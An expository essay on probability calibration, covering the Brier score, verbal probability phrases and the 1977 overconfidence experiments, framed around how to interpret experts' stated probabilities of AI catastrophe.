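# How well intuitive probability estimates match reality, and what that means for expert predictions of AI catastrophe

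## Calibration, and the difference between a belief, a stated probability and a frequency

Calibration is how closely the probabilities people give to statements match how often those statements turn out to be true. A person who says "99 percent" about a hundred unrelated statements is well calibrated if about 99 of them are true, and overconfident if only 80 are. The subject grew out of weather forecasting. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, begins with W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer of Western Australia, who urged in 1906 that every prediction include a number for how sure the forecaster was. By the late 1950s psychologists were running laboratory experiments on calibration.

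The same question now arises about artificial intelligence. Researchers, executives and commentators publish their P(doom), an informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Their figures range from about 0 to above 99 percent.

### Two gaps behind one number

Suppose an engineer says she is 99 percent sure that a bridge will hold. If that is her underlying belief, she should be willing to risk up to 99 dollars to win one dollar if the bridge holds. If she won't risk 20 dollars to win one, and a dislike of betting isn't the reason, her belief is below about 95 percent. The difference between her belief and her stated probability is a reporting gap. But she may be exactly as sure as she says and still be overconfident, because one in ten of the bridges she says this about falls down. The difference between the stated probability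 and the hit rate, meaning the share of statements given a certain probability that turn out true, is a calibration gap.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, made the same distinction for meteorologists. He used "consistency" for how closely a forecast matches the forecaster's judgment, and "quality" for how closely it matches the weather. Outsiders can usually measure only quality. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, evaluated 590 days of temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City, but said they could not assess consistency because they had no access to what the forecasters really thought.

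We can't tell from a poor hit rate alone what went wrong. Someone who says 99 percent and is right 80 percent of the time may believe 99 percent and be overconfident, or may believe 80 percent and exaggerate.

One small experiment by Gordon Pitz, described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, compared people's stated probabilities with their private beliefs. Pitz asked six people to divide the possible values of an unknown quantity into three ranges that they considered equally likely. A few days later, he let them choose among bets on their own ranges. If the ranges had matched their beliefs, they should have had no preference, but they strongly preferred to bet on the middle one. In a similar task about the populations of countries, the truth fell in the middle range only 16 percent of the time, about half as often as it should have. People's middle ranges were therefore too narrow, and the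 bettors apparently had even more confidence in theirs than their stated probabilities implied. Six people is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that private beliefs are always more modest than stated probabilities.

### Hit rates, and what one outcome can show

To measure calibration, an experimenter collects many statements to which a person has assigned probabilities, groups those with similar probabilities (everything from 60 to 69 percent, say), and works out what share of each group is true. Plotting these shares against the stated probabilities gives a calibration curve. The curve is the diagonal for a perfectly calibrated person and flatter for an overconfident one. When an overconfident person gives statements a probability of 90 to 99 percent, perhaps 75 percent of them are true, and when they give 10 to 19 percent, perhaps 25 percent are.

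Overconfidence is easy to overlook when the stated probability is low. Someone who gives an event a 1 percent chance is also giving a 99 percent chance that it won't happen. If such events happen one time in ten, that person is as overconfident as someone who says "99 percent" about things that fail to happen one time in ten.

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself compared with other people, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers often test the last, called overprecision, by asking for a range. A person might be asked for a low and a high figure for the population of Brazil that she is 98 percent sure contain the true value between them. If she is well calibrated, about 2 percent of the true values should fall outside her ranges over many such questions.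 In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, 20 to 50 percent typically fell outside the ranges people gave.

Judging calibration takes many statements. If someone gives an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, that doesn't show the estimate was wrong, because 70 percent leaves a 30 percent chance that it won't happen. A single outcome can refute only a stated probability of 0 or 100 percent, because only those rule out an outcome entirely. But if someone gives 70 percent to each of 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, an example used by Lichtenstein and colleagues, the estimates are clearly off.

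One outcome can still count as evidence. Suppose Ann gave an event a 99 percent chance, Bob gave it 50 percent, and it did not happen. Bob gave this result a probability of 0.5 and Ann gave it 0.01, so it favours his estimate over hers by fifty to one. That is strong evidence against Ann's estimate, though even if she is well calibrated, she should be wrong about once in every hundred such claims.

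A record with no mistakes is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks. Someone who says 99 percent but is right 95 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of making no mistakes in 20 independent statements (0.95 to the power of 20). Someone who says 99.9 percent but is right 99 percent of the time has about the same chance of making none in 100. Distinguishing 99 from 99.9 percent takes something like a thousand cases, and few people have stated a probability of 99.9 percent that many times on questions that anyone could check.

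People also don't discover their own miscalibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues quote Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who observed that nobody naturally groups past events by the probability they gave them, and without doing this a person cannot notice that only half of her 90-percent predictions came true. Faulty memory makes miscalibration even harder to notice. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found that people later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events that happened, and lower ones to events that did not.

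### The Brier score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way of scoring weather forecasters that would not tempt them to play the system by forecasting something other than what they expected. His answer, in the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

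Here N is the number of statements, pᵢ is the probability stated for the i-th one, and oᵢ is 1 if it proved true and 0 if not. Lower is better. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.)

If a person is 90 percent confident in each of 100 statements and 70 are true, each true statement has a squared error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one has a squared error of (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.7 + 24.3 = 25, so her average score is 0.25. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50 percent every time would also score 0.25, because the squared error would be 0.5² whether a statement was true or false. Her overconfidence therefore cancelled the whole benefit of being right 70 percent of the time. She would have scored 0.21 if she had said 70 percent throughout, and 0.29 if she had said 99 percent, which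 is worse than answering 50 percent every time.

The score rewards honesty for a reason that takes one line of algebra. If a person's underlying belief is q and she states p, she expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't control the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals q. So by her own estimate, she will score best on average if she states the probability she believes. Brier expected forecasters to learn this from experience, and wrote that a forecaster who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself".

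But the penalty for slightly misstating a belief is small. Someone who believes 90 percent and says 99 adds only 0.09², or about 0.008, to their expected penalty. A strong social reason to sound certain could easily outweigh that.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Forecasts can have stated probabilities that closely match hit rates and still not be useful. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. This forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out true than to things that turn out false. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable (the meteorologists' word for calibrated) forecasts are generally easy to produce if they don't have to be informative.

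The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score so that the two qualities can be read separately:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

The uncertainty is c(1 − c), where c is the share of statements that are true. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and their hit rates. Resolution is the average squared difference between those hit rates and c. For the person who said 90 percent a hundred times and was right 70 times, uncertainty plus calibration error minus resolution is 0.21 + 0.04 − 0 = 0.25.

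Suppose two people judge the same 100 statements, half of which are true. The first gives every statement a 50 percent chance of being true. The second gives 50 of the statements a 99 percent chance, and 40 of those are true. The second gives the other 50 a 1 percent chance, and 10 of those are true.

| | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50 percent | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
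| Says 99 or 1 percent | 0.25 | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.196 |
| The same person, corrected to 80 and 20 percent | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The second person is badly overconfident, since she is wrong twenty times as often as her stated probabilities imply, but she is still the better one to consult. An overconfident expert can therefore still be informative, and it may be sensible to keep her ranking of what is likely and unlikely while making her probabilities less extreme.

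That correction is called recalibration, and the last row of the table shows the possible gain. Zhu and Ebert point out in their account of forecast verification that statistical adjustment can always in principle repair calibration but cannot add resolution. If someone always says 50, for example, no correction can use their answers to tell which events are more likely.

Lichtenstein and colleagues stress that the questions used to work out a recalibration must match the new questions in difficulty. They also note that recalibrated numbers will not generally obey the laws of probability. Suppose a person gives 99 percent to each of two independent events and, correctly, 98 percent to both happening. If her record shows that her 99s should be read as 80 and her 98s as 79, the corrected numbers are inconsistent, because two independent events that each have an 80 percent chance have a 64 percent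 chance of both happening. Her original numbers were consistent but still far off, so consistency among a person's probabilities does not guarantee calibration.

### Odds, and the distance between 99 and 99.9

Odds show differences between probabilities near certainty more clearly than percentages do. The odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 99 percent is 99 to 1. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

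| Stated probability | Odds | Log odds | False statements expected in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 9.2 | 1 |

The scale is useful because evidence adds up on it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how much more probable that evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false. This factor is the same whatever the starting odds, and multiplying the odds by it adds a fixed amount to the log odds. Going from 50 to 90 percent takes evidence with a factor of 9. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes a factor of about 10, which is slightly more evidence, although the probability rises by only 0.9 percentage points. Probabilities below 50 percent mirror those above it, with 1 percent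 at −4.6 and 0.1 percent at −6.9. Probabilities of exactly 0 and 100 percent are infinitely far out, so no finite amount of evidence can reach them.

The Brier score barely reflects such differences. The penalty for a false statement is 0.980 at 99 percent confidence and 0.998 at 99.9 percent, so a forecaster risks almost no extra penalty by claiming the higher confidence. People also find it hard to think in log odds. Lichtenstein and colleagues report an experiment in which a group had to answer on a log-odds scale and did poorly.

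### Why the errors matter, and the event that happens once

Lichtenstein and colleagues cite work by Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards showing that fairly large errors in a probability usually do the decision maker little harm, but they add two exceptions. The first is a decision that depends on whether the probability is above a threshold. If a treatment is worth giving only when the chance of a disease is above 40 percent, a doctor who estimates 45 percent when 35 was warranted will choose wrongly. The second is a decision with enormous stakes, and their example is nuclear power safety. Analysts there combined expert estimates at several levels, each with its own range, and if every range is too narrow, the errors compound instead of cancelling. The stakes of an AI catastrophe are also enormous, and a decision about whether to halt a technology may involve a threshold as well.

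An AI catastrophe would also happen at most once, and some hold that this makes estimates of its probability meaningless. Vranas, in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, examines an argument by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer that draws on the frequentist view, which defines a probability as a frequency in a series. On that view, the probability of a single case is meaningless, and there is no standard by which a judgment about it could be mistaken. Lichtenstein and colleagues instead adopt the subjective view of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. A P(doom) of 99 percent then has a clear meaning, since it implies what its holder should be willing to bet or give up, even though there is no "correct" figure in the world to compare it with.

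On the subjective view, a single P(doom) is still hard to check, because one estimate has no hit rate. If it has no date, no number of uneventful years can refute even a claim of 100 percent, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score it. But people who state a P(doom) usually state other probabilities too. Each election, court case or bridge is a single case, and a hundred forecasts about them together have a hit rate. Researchers can therefore measure how often people who say "99 percent" were right on questions that have been answered. Much of the disagreement about the extreme estimates is about whether those records carry over to AI.

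## What people mean by "likely" and "almost certain"

People usually describe risks in words such as "likely", and we can't check the accuracy of those estimates without deciding what number each word stands for. Readers often disagree about that number, and sometimes so do the people who chose the word.

### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates told senior US officials that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to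 the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent (Kent 1964, *Words of Estimative Probability*).

No attack came, so a board member who had put the chance at 20 percent would have received a Brier score of 0.04, and one who had put it at 80 percent would have received 0.64. But nobody could score the phrase they had both approved. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had only seemed to agree on the earlier ones.

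He and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give the phrases fixed meanings. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but gave this up because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five levels: "almost certain" (93 percent, give or take 6), "probable" (75, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50, give or take 10), "probably not" (30, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7, give or take 5). They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out modifiers such as "serious".

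Even Kent didn't follow the scale exactly. He lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which is about 30 percent on the chart, but in a note under the chart he says "unlikely" means about one chance in four.

Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision, and according to the CIA's later introduction to the essay, his efforts to quantify "did not prevail". Intelligence agencies have since adopted official vocabularies, but Dhami (2018) found that analysts use many phrases outside them and may use some of the official ones differently than the agencies advise.

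In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put numbers on such phrases. He counted a consensus when at least 70 percent of people came within 10 points of the most common answer. The analysts agreed on "almost certainly", with 99 percent within 10 points of 90, and on "probably", with 90 percent within 10 points of 75. They did not agree on "serious possibility", where only 49 percent came within 10 points of the most common answer and the answers had two separate peaks. The policy officers tended to give lower numbers than the analysts, so readers of an estimate were likely to take it as less certain than its writers intended.

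But Wark's test is lenient near certainty. An analyst who takes "almost certainly" to mean 80 percent and one who takes it to mean 100 both count towards the consensus, although the first expects to be wrong one time in five and the second never.

### Numbers from officers and from a large quiz

NATO intelligence analysts later ran a similar test on 23 officers, ranking from squadron leader to lieutenant general. The officers read sentences that differed only in the probability phrase, such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", and wrote down the percentage they thought each phrase meant. Most agreed on what "better than even" meant, but their answers for the other phrases generally varied widely. The officers knew Kent's scale but evidently weren't using it.

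Twenty-three people are too few to measure the spread well. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski has since collected 5,174 sets of answers through an online quiz, in which each person gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order (*CAPphrase*, 2026). Thimons calculated the medians and spreads (*Tidy Tuesday*, 2026). The table compares some of these results with Kent's ranges, all in percent. The last column leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of the answers.

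| Phrase | Kent's range | Median answer | Middle 80 percent of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99 | 95 | 90–99 |
| Highly likely | 87–99 | 90 | 75–95 |
| Likely | 63–87 | 75 | 60–85 |
| Realistic possibility | none | 60 | 25–80 |
| About even | 40–60 | 50 | 50–50 |
| Might happen | none | 40 | 15–60 |
| Unlikely | 20–40 | 20 | 5–30 |
| Highly unlikely | none | 5 | 1–20 |
| Almost no chance | none | 2 | 1–10 |

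"Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of all 19 phrases. It is also an official term in Britain for a 40 to 50 percent chance, as Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*.

Thimons concludes that words for near-certainty are quite reliable, because the answers for "almost certain" lie within a few percentage points of each other. In odds, however, they range from 9 to 1 up to 99 to 1, a factor of 11. That is nearly as wide as the range for "realistic possibility", where 25 to 80 percent is a factor of 12. The range for "highly unlikely" is wider still, a factor of about 25. If an expert calls a catastrophe "highly unlikely", one reader may think of a 1 percent chance and another of a 20 percent chance, and they would probably want very different precautions.

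The quiz takers were volunteers, mostly from Britain and the United States and mostly well educated, so the spread in the general population may be larger. They also rounded heavily. More than half of their answers were multiples of 10, almost a third ended in 5, and one person in five rounded every answer. Someone who uses only multiples of five can't give an answer between 95 and 100, so their 95 may mean 97 or 98.

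Other studies put the top of the scale slightly lower. A table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several surveys, in which people took "certain" to mean 96 percent on average, "almost certain" 92 percent and "very likely" 85 percent.

Much of the variation in what these words mean comes from differences between people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarises several literature reviews suggesting that each person uses the words fairly consistently, though other studies dispute this. If the reviews are right, a reader should be able to learn what a particular expert means by "likely", but not from a general table.

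### The climate panel's official vocabulary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines its probability terms in a table in its reports. "Very likely" means a probability above 90 percent, and "very unlikely" means one below 10 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understand the terms this way. They gave 223 people 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the panel had intended in each. One group saw only the sentences, and a second also saw the table. The third group's sentences included the official range, and the fourth group's included a narrower range within it.

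Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say "Not"*, reanalysed the answers. These are the average best estimates, in percent:

| What readers saw | "Very likely" (officially above 90) | "Very unlikely" (officially below 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 81 | 35 |
| Words and the official table | 82 | 31 |
| Official range in each sentence | 83 | 30 |
| Narrower range in each sentence | 86 | 23 |

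Every average falls outside the official range, on the side closer to 50 percent. Putting the range inside the sentence made a statistically significant difference to the averages, but giving it in a separate table did not. A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent.

The figures for "very unlikely" probably exaggerate the problem. In one of the sentences, heat waves were "very unlikely" *not* to become more frequent, and Smithson and colleagues suspect that such double negatives confused people. A reader who mixes up the two events and answers 95 instead of 5 raises the average a lot. But this confusion can't explain the 81 percent for "very likely", since those sentences had no double negatives.

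*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports the same tendency towards the middle in a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Readers in all 25 samples gave numbers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the numerical range appeared beside the word each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", readers' answers matched the official meanings more often and varied less, and they distinguished the terms better.

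Budescu also wants the panel to change its definitions. He and his colleagues based new ranges on how Americans use the words. About 40 percent of the estimates by Australian and British readers were consistent with these ranges, compared with 26 percent for the official ones. Part of that gain comes from the new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" being wider, since wider ranges include more answers.

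American intelligence terms show a milder version of the same pattern. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested 924 people on the official US vocabulary. When the phrases stood alone, the numbers people gave matched the guidelines reasonably well, but they put "almost certainly" too low and "almost no chance" too high.

Because of these differences, we can't judge a forecaster's calibration from her words without knowing what she meant by them. Suppose 85 percent of the events she calls "very likely" happen. She is overconfident by the climate panel's table, but perfectly calibrated by the average meaning in the combined surveys.

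### Why the same word gets different numbers

The number people attach to "likely" depends partly on the subject. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 19 professional avalanche forecasters put numbers on the word. Their answers averaged 48 percent and ranged from 8 to 64, all below the median of 75 percent in Kucharski's quiz. The 112 forecast users in the study averaged 50 percent.

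Avalanche forecasters may read "likely" this way because avalanches are uncommon on any given slope. Thomas Wallsten and colleagues found in 1986 that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event has a higher *base rate*, meaning that it happens more often in general. "A slight chance of rain" may therefore suggest a larger number than "a slight chance of an earthquake".

The severity of an outcome also affects how people interpret these phrases. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of this research, cites three studies in which people took a phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome was worse, even with base rates held equal. One plausible explanation is politeness. A patient may suspect that a doctor who calls a serious complication "possible" is softening bad news, and adjust the number upwards. Human extinction has no precedent, which should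 lower the probability people read into a phrase, but it is also as severe as an outcome can be, which should raise it. These studies don't show which effect is stronger in that case.

People also choose these words to suit their purpose. You might call a friend's success "possible" to encourage her or "not certain" to warn her to be careful, even if you have the same probability in mind both times. Kent ran into this problem with his own scale, where the correct word for a 30 percent chance is "improbable". He admits that when the event is important, this word will probably sound more dismissive than the analyst intends. "A serious possibility" would get the reader's attention, but it could suggest anything from 20 to 80 percent.

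"Possible" is especially unreliable because it has two ordinary meanings. It can mean only that something isn't ruled out, or that its chance is low but worth mentioning. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), the numbers people assign to "possible" vary more than those for any other common probability word, with some near zero and others near 50%.

### Words or numbers

The main argument for using words is that they don't imply more precision than the speaker has. An analyst who has seen a few ambiguous photographs may have no reason to say 60 rather than 70 percent, and "probably" reflects that. Most people also find words more natural. Kent's opponents added that many readers pick up only the general meaning of a text, so they would gain nothing from a carefully chosen number. Kent agreed that this was true but deplored it.

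Vagueness also protects the speaker, which is a worse reason to prefer it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) describe vague probabilities in national security as "both common and deliberate". Kent thought he and his colleagues, knowingly or not, looked for phrases that seemed definite but freed them from responsibility.

Numbers don't have to imply false precision, because a speaker can give a range. "Between 50 and 80 percent" expresses as much uncertainty as "probably" does, and it shows the reader how much. A speaker who can't narrow the range at all can say so, and Kent used "possible" for that purpose.

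Numbers can also be checked. Jeffrey Friedman was able to find "overwhelming" overconfidence among nearly 1,900 national security officials, as ScienceBlog reports, because he could compare their assessments with the facts. Numbers are easier to combine, too. In the four experiments of *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, both intelligence analysts and other people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities more accurately and consistently with single numbers such as 0.75 than with words. This matters when a forecast depends on several steps. If each of four steps has a 75 percent chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is only 32 percent, which is hard to see from "likely" repeated four times.

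Replacing words with numbers can still lose information. From "there is a 45 percent chance" alone, a listener can't tell whether to hope or to worry, or how much evidence supports the estimate. But the experiments with the climate panel's terms suggest that writers can use both, since readers understood the words better when a numerical range appeared next to them.

Numbers are most useful for very small and very large probabilities, because the official vocabularies have too few terms to distinguish between them. The lowest term in the climate panel's 2007 table is "exceptionally unlikely", for anything below 1 percent. A one-in-200 chance of a catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance would get the same label, though the first is 5,000 times as large.

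People can also use numbers as loosely as words. Kent includes "a million to one" among the expressions that people use lightly and with great confidence in ordinary conversation. Someone who says "99 percent" may likewise mean only "almost certain", and one way to find out is to ask what they would bet.

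## The 1977 experiments on answers held with 99 percent confidence or more

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), the Oregon psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how often people are wrong when they feel sure. They asked general-knowledge questions, because they could look up the right answers, and had people estimate the probability that each of their answers was right. They concentrated on the answers people were most confident about, and offered people a bet on them.

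### "Certain", and a million to one

In Experiment 1, people answered questions such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. They chose an answer and wrote down the probability that it was correct, from 0.50 for a pure guess to 1.00 for complete certainty. Other groups either supplied the answer themselves or judged the probability that a single statement was true.

Depending on the format, 72 to 83 percent of the answers given a probability of 1.00 were correct, when all of them should have been. When a question had only two options, each error meant that the option the person had ruled out was true, so the result is equally good evidence that people are overconfident when they call something impossible.

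But answers of 1.00 are hard to study because 1.00 is the top of the scale, so the same answer may come from people who are 97 percent sure and round up and from people who are far more certain.

Experiment 2 therefore used odds, which have no upper limit. For each of more than a hundred pairs of causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning, participants picked the one that was more frequent in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. Plous notes in his textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that stated odds and hit rates agreed fairly well up to about 3:1, or 75 percent. As the stated odds increased from 3:1 to 100:1, the hit rate hardly rose.

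When people gave odds of 100:1 that an answer was right, which is about 99 percent confidence, 73 percent of their answers were correct. That accuracy justified odds of only about 2.7:1.

The table shows the hit rates at two levels of stated odds in this experiment and the next two. The brackets show the odds that each hit rate would have justified.

| Stated odds | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
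|---|---|---|---|
| 100:1 (99%) | 73% (2.7:1) | 87% (6.7:1) | 80% (4:1) |
| 1,000,000:1 (99.9999%) | 90% (9:1) | 96% (24:1) | 94% (16:1) |

When participants gave odds of a million to one that they were right, they got between 4 and 10 of every hundred answers wrong. A calibrated person giving those odds would expect to get about one in a million wrong.

In all three experiments, people were right more often when they gave odds of a million to one than when they gave 100:1, so they could tell to some extent which of their near-certain answers were safest. But they greatly exaggerated the difference. The stated odds were 10,000 times higher, while the odds justified by the hit rates were three or four times higher. In natural log-odds, people claimed a difference of 9.2, and their answers supported one of about 1.3.

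### What a lecture on probability changed

People who rarely use odds may not realise how much they are claiming when they write 1,000:1, so the researchers began Experiment 3 with a 20-minute lecture on how odds relate to probabilities. They also gave participants a chart for converting between the two, and explained that someone who is only slightly more sure than not can use odds between 1:1 and 2:1.

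People did somewhat better than in Experiment 2. At odds of 100:1, 13 percent of their answers were wrong, down from 27 percent. Since each experiment tested different people, the lecture may not explain the whole improvement. In Experiment 4, the error rate at 100:1 was back up to 20 percent.

Even an error rate of 13 percent is about thirteen times what it should be at odds of 100:1. Plous adds that when people who had heard the lecture gave odds of 1,000:1, odds of about 5:1 would have been right. The lecture may have stopped some people from using large numbers carelessly, but people who understood the scale still gave odds that were much too high.

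### The offer of a bet

Outside a laboratory, we often can't tell whether people believe the extreme odds they give. NASA officially estimated that one space shuttle launch in 100,000 would end in catastrophe, but Challenger exploded on the shuttle program's twenty-fifth mission. If the estimate had been right, the chance of a disaster within 25 launches would have been about 1 in 4,000. Plous asks whether NASA was that confident or only needed to appear so. Experimenters can investigate whether people believe their estimates by asking them to bet money on them.

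In Experiment 4, after people had finished answering, the researchers proposed a game using the answers to which each participant had given odds of 50:1 or more. The participant would pay one dollar for each of these answers that was wrong. For each of the same answers, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones, so that the odds against drawing red were also 50:1. The experimenter would pay the participant one dollar if the chip was red, and would put each chip back after drawing it.

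Suppose a participant had 51 such answers. On average, the experimenter would draw one red chip and pay her a dollar. If she believed the odds she had written down, she would expect at most one wrong answer, and so to break even or come out ahead. But if she privately thought that one in ten was wrong, she would expect to lose about four dollars and should refuse.

Of the 42 participants, 39 said they would play the game. If they had played for money, they would have lost more than $140 in total, or over $3.50 each on average.

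Anyone who had written "50:1" while believing something more like 5:1 could easily have backed out, and only three people did. This is good evidence that most of the overconfidence was real and not just exaggeration on paper. In Gordon Pitz's small betting experiment, people also seemed at least as confident in private as their stated probabilities implied.

Accepting the offer was only limited evidence that people trusted their estimates. Nobody in Experiment 4 won or lost anything, and it is easy to say yes to a hypothetical game. Refusing would also have been slightly embarrassing, because it meant admitting that the numbers they had just written down were wrong. Some people may simply have liked the idea of a game.

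The researchers met part of this objection by actually playing the bets in a further replication. Thirteen of 19 people (68 percent) agreed to play, compared with 93 percent in Experiment 4. They were wrong on 12 percent of the answers they had rated at 50:1 or higher, and all 13 lost between $1 and $11, though the experimenters waived the losses. Some of the six who refused may have doubted their own numbers, and others may have disliked gambling. The sample is too small to say much about the difference between the experiments, but it suggests that a hypothetical bet overstates how many people will stand by their odds.

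The game also couldn't test whether people believed the very highest odds they gave. Anyone who thought her answers were at least 98 percent likely to be right had reason to accept the bets, whether she had written 50:1 or 1,000,000:1. The bets therefore support the view that people who gave very high odds were sincerely almost certain, but they don't show that anyone who wrote "a million to one" believed that figure. Such a person may have had both a calibration gap and a reporting gap.

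Low stakes could also have made people careless. Plous thinks this is unlikely to explain the results and cites a 1974 study by Joan Sieber in which overconfidence increased when people had more incentive to do well.

### Why people were so sure

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein thought the main cause was that people forget how much of memory and perception is reconstruction. We rebuild a memory from fragments and fill the gaps with inferences, usually without noticing, but we tend to treat it as a recording that we either have or don't have. Many people who get the absinthe question wrong, for example, confuse absinthe with amethyst, a precious stone. The mistake may feel to them just like remembering a fact, and because they don't know they have inferred anything, they have no reason to lower their confidence.

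They also considered the possibility that people have a fairly accurate sense of which answers are doubtful, but translate it badly into probabilities or odds because they aren't used to expressing confidence in numbers.

The unfamiliar scale plausibly explains some of the results at a million to one, since few people have a feel for how that differs from ten thousand to one. It is a less convincing explanation for Experiment 1, because everyone knows what it means to be certain. Rounding can't explain that result. If people had written 1.00 whenever they were at least 95 percent sure, and had otherwise been calibrated, at least 95 percent of those answers would have been correct.

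Two of the three psychologists, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, later tested the scale explanation directly. In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration* (1981), they gave 71 people 200 two-choice questions. About half received the usual short instructions. The others read three closely typed pages that explained calibration, compared a calibrated person to an accurate thermometer, and gave the results of two imaginary participants, one of whom was overconfident and got only 80 percent of his "1.0" answers right. They also read that a perfectly calibrated person is never wrong when she says 1.0.

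The long instructions made no significant difference to any measure. Men who had read them were right on 83 percent of their "1.0" answers and women on 79 percent, almost exactly the record of the imaginary man they had just read about. With the short instructions, the figures were 84 and 82 percent.

In *Categorical Confidence* (1983), Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein tried a procedure that had people compare how much they knew about different questions. It put less emphasis on producing a number. Apart from a few small improvements, people did no better than in other experiments.

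Some evidence does suggest that the problem was partly in translating feelings of confidence into numbers. In a training study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and learned after each session how well calibrated they had been. Their average overconfidence fell from 6.3 to 2.0 percentage points, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. People don't learn to examine their memories that quickly, so they had probably just learned to write down smaller numbers. But the improvement did not carry over to tasks that used the same scale with different subject matter, as it should have if people had simply corrected their use of the scale.

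In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that people look mainly for evidence in favour of the answer they have chosen. They had 68 people answer ten questions in the usual way. Before answering another ten, the same people wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option. Average overconfidence fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percentage points, even though nobody told the participants how they were doing or explained the scale any further. About two-thirds of this improvement came from choosing the right answer more often, and the rest from giving lower probabilities.

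A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which kind of reason mattered. Writing one reason for the chosen answer left overconfidence almost unchanged, at 9.4 points compared with 9.8. Writing one reason against it reduced overconfidence from 7.4 to 5.2 points. That drop could have been due to chance, though the accompanying improvement in calibration was statistically significant. People evidently found it difficult to argue against their own answers. Of the 66 asked to do so, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons for their answers, and the researchers excluded them.

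These results fit the idea that people are overconfident because they overlook reasons they might be wrong, and not only because they are bad with numbers. But listing reasons helped least at the top of the scale, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers rated 0.9 or 1.0. Perhaps people who feel certain can't think of a reason against their answer, or don't take it seriously when they do.

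### Later results

The 1981 experiment also replicated Experiment 1, with similar results. Across both sets of instructions, 84 percent of the men's "1.0" answers and 81 percent of the women's were right. Men gave "1.0" for 31 percent of their answers and women for 22 percent. Only 5 of the 71 participants showed no overconfidence on average, so a few reckless people can't have produced the result.

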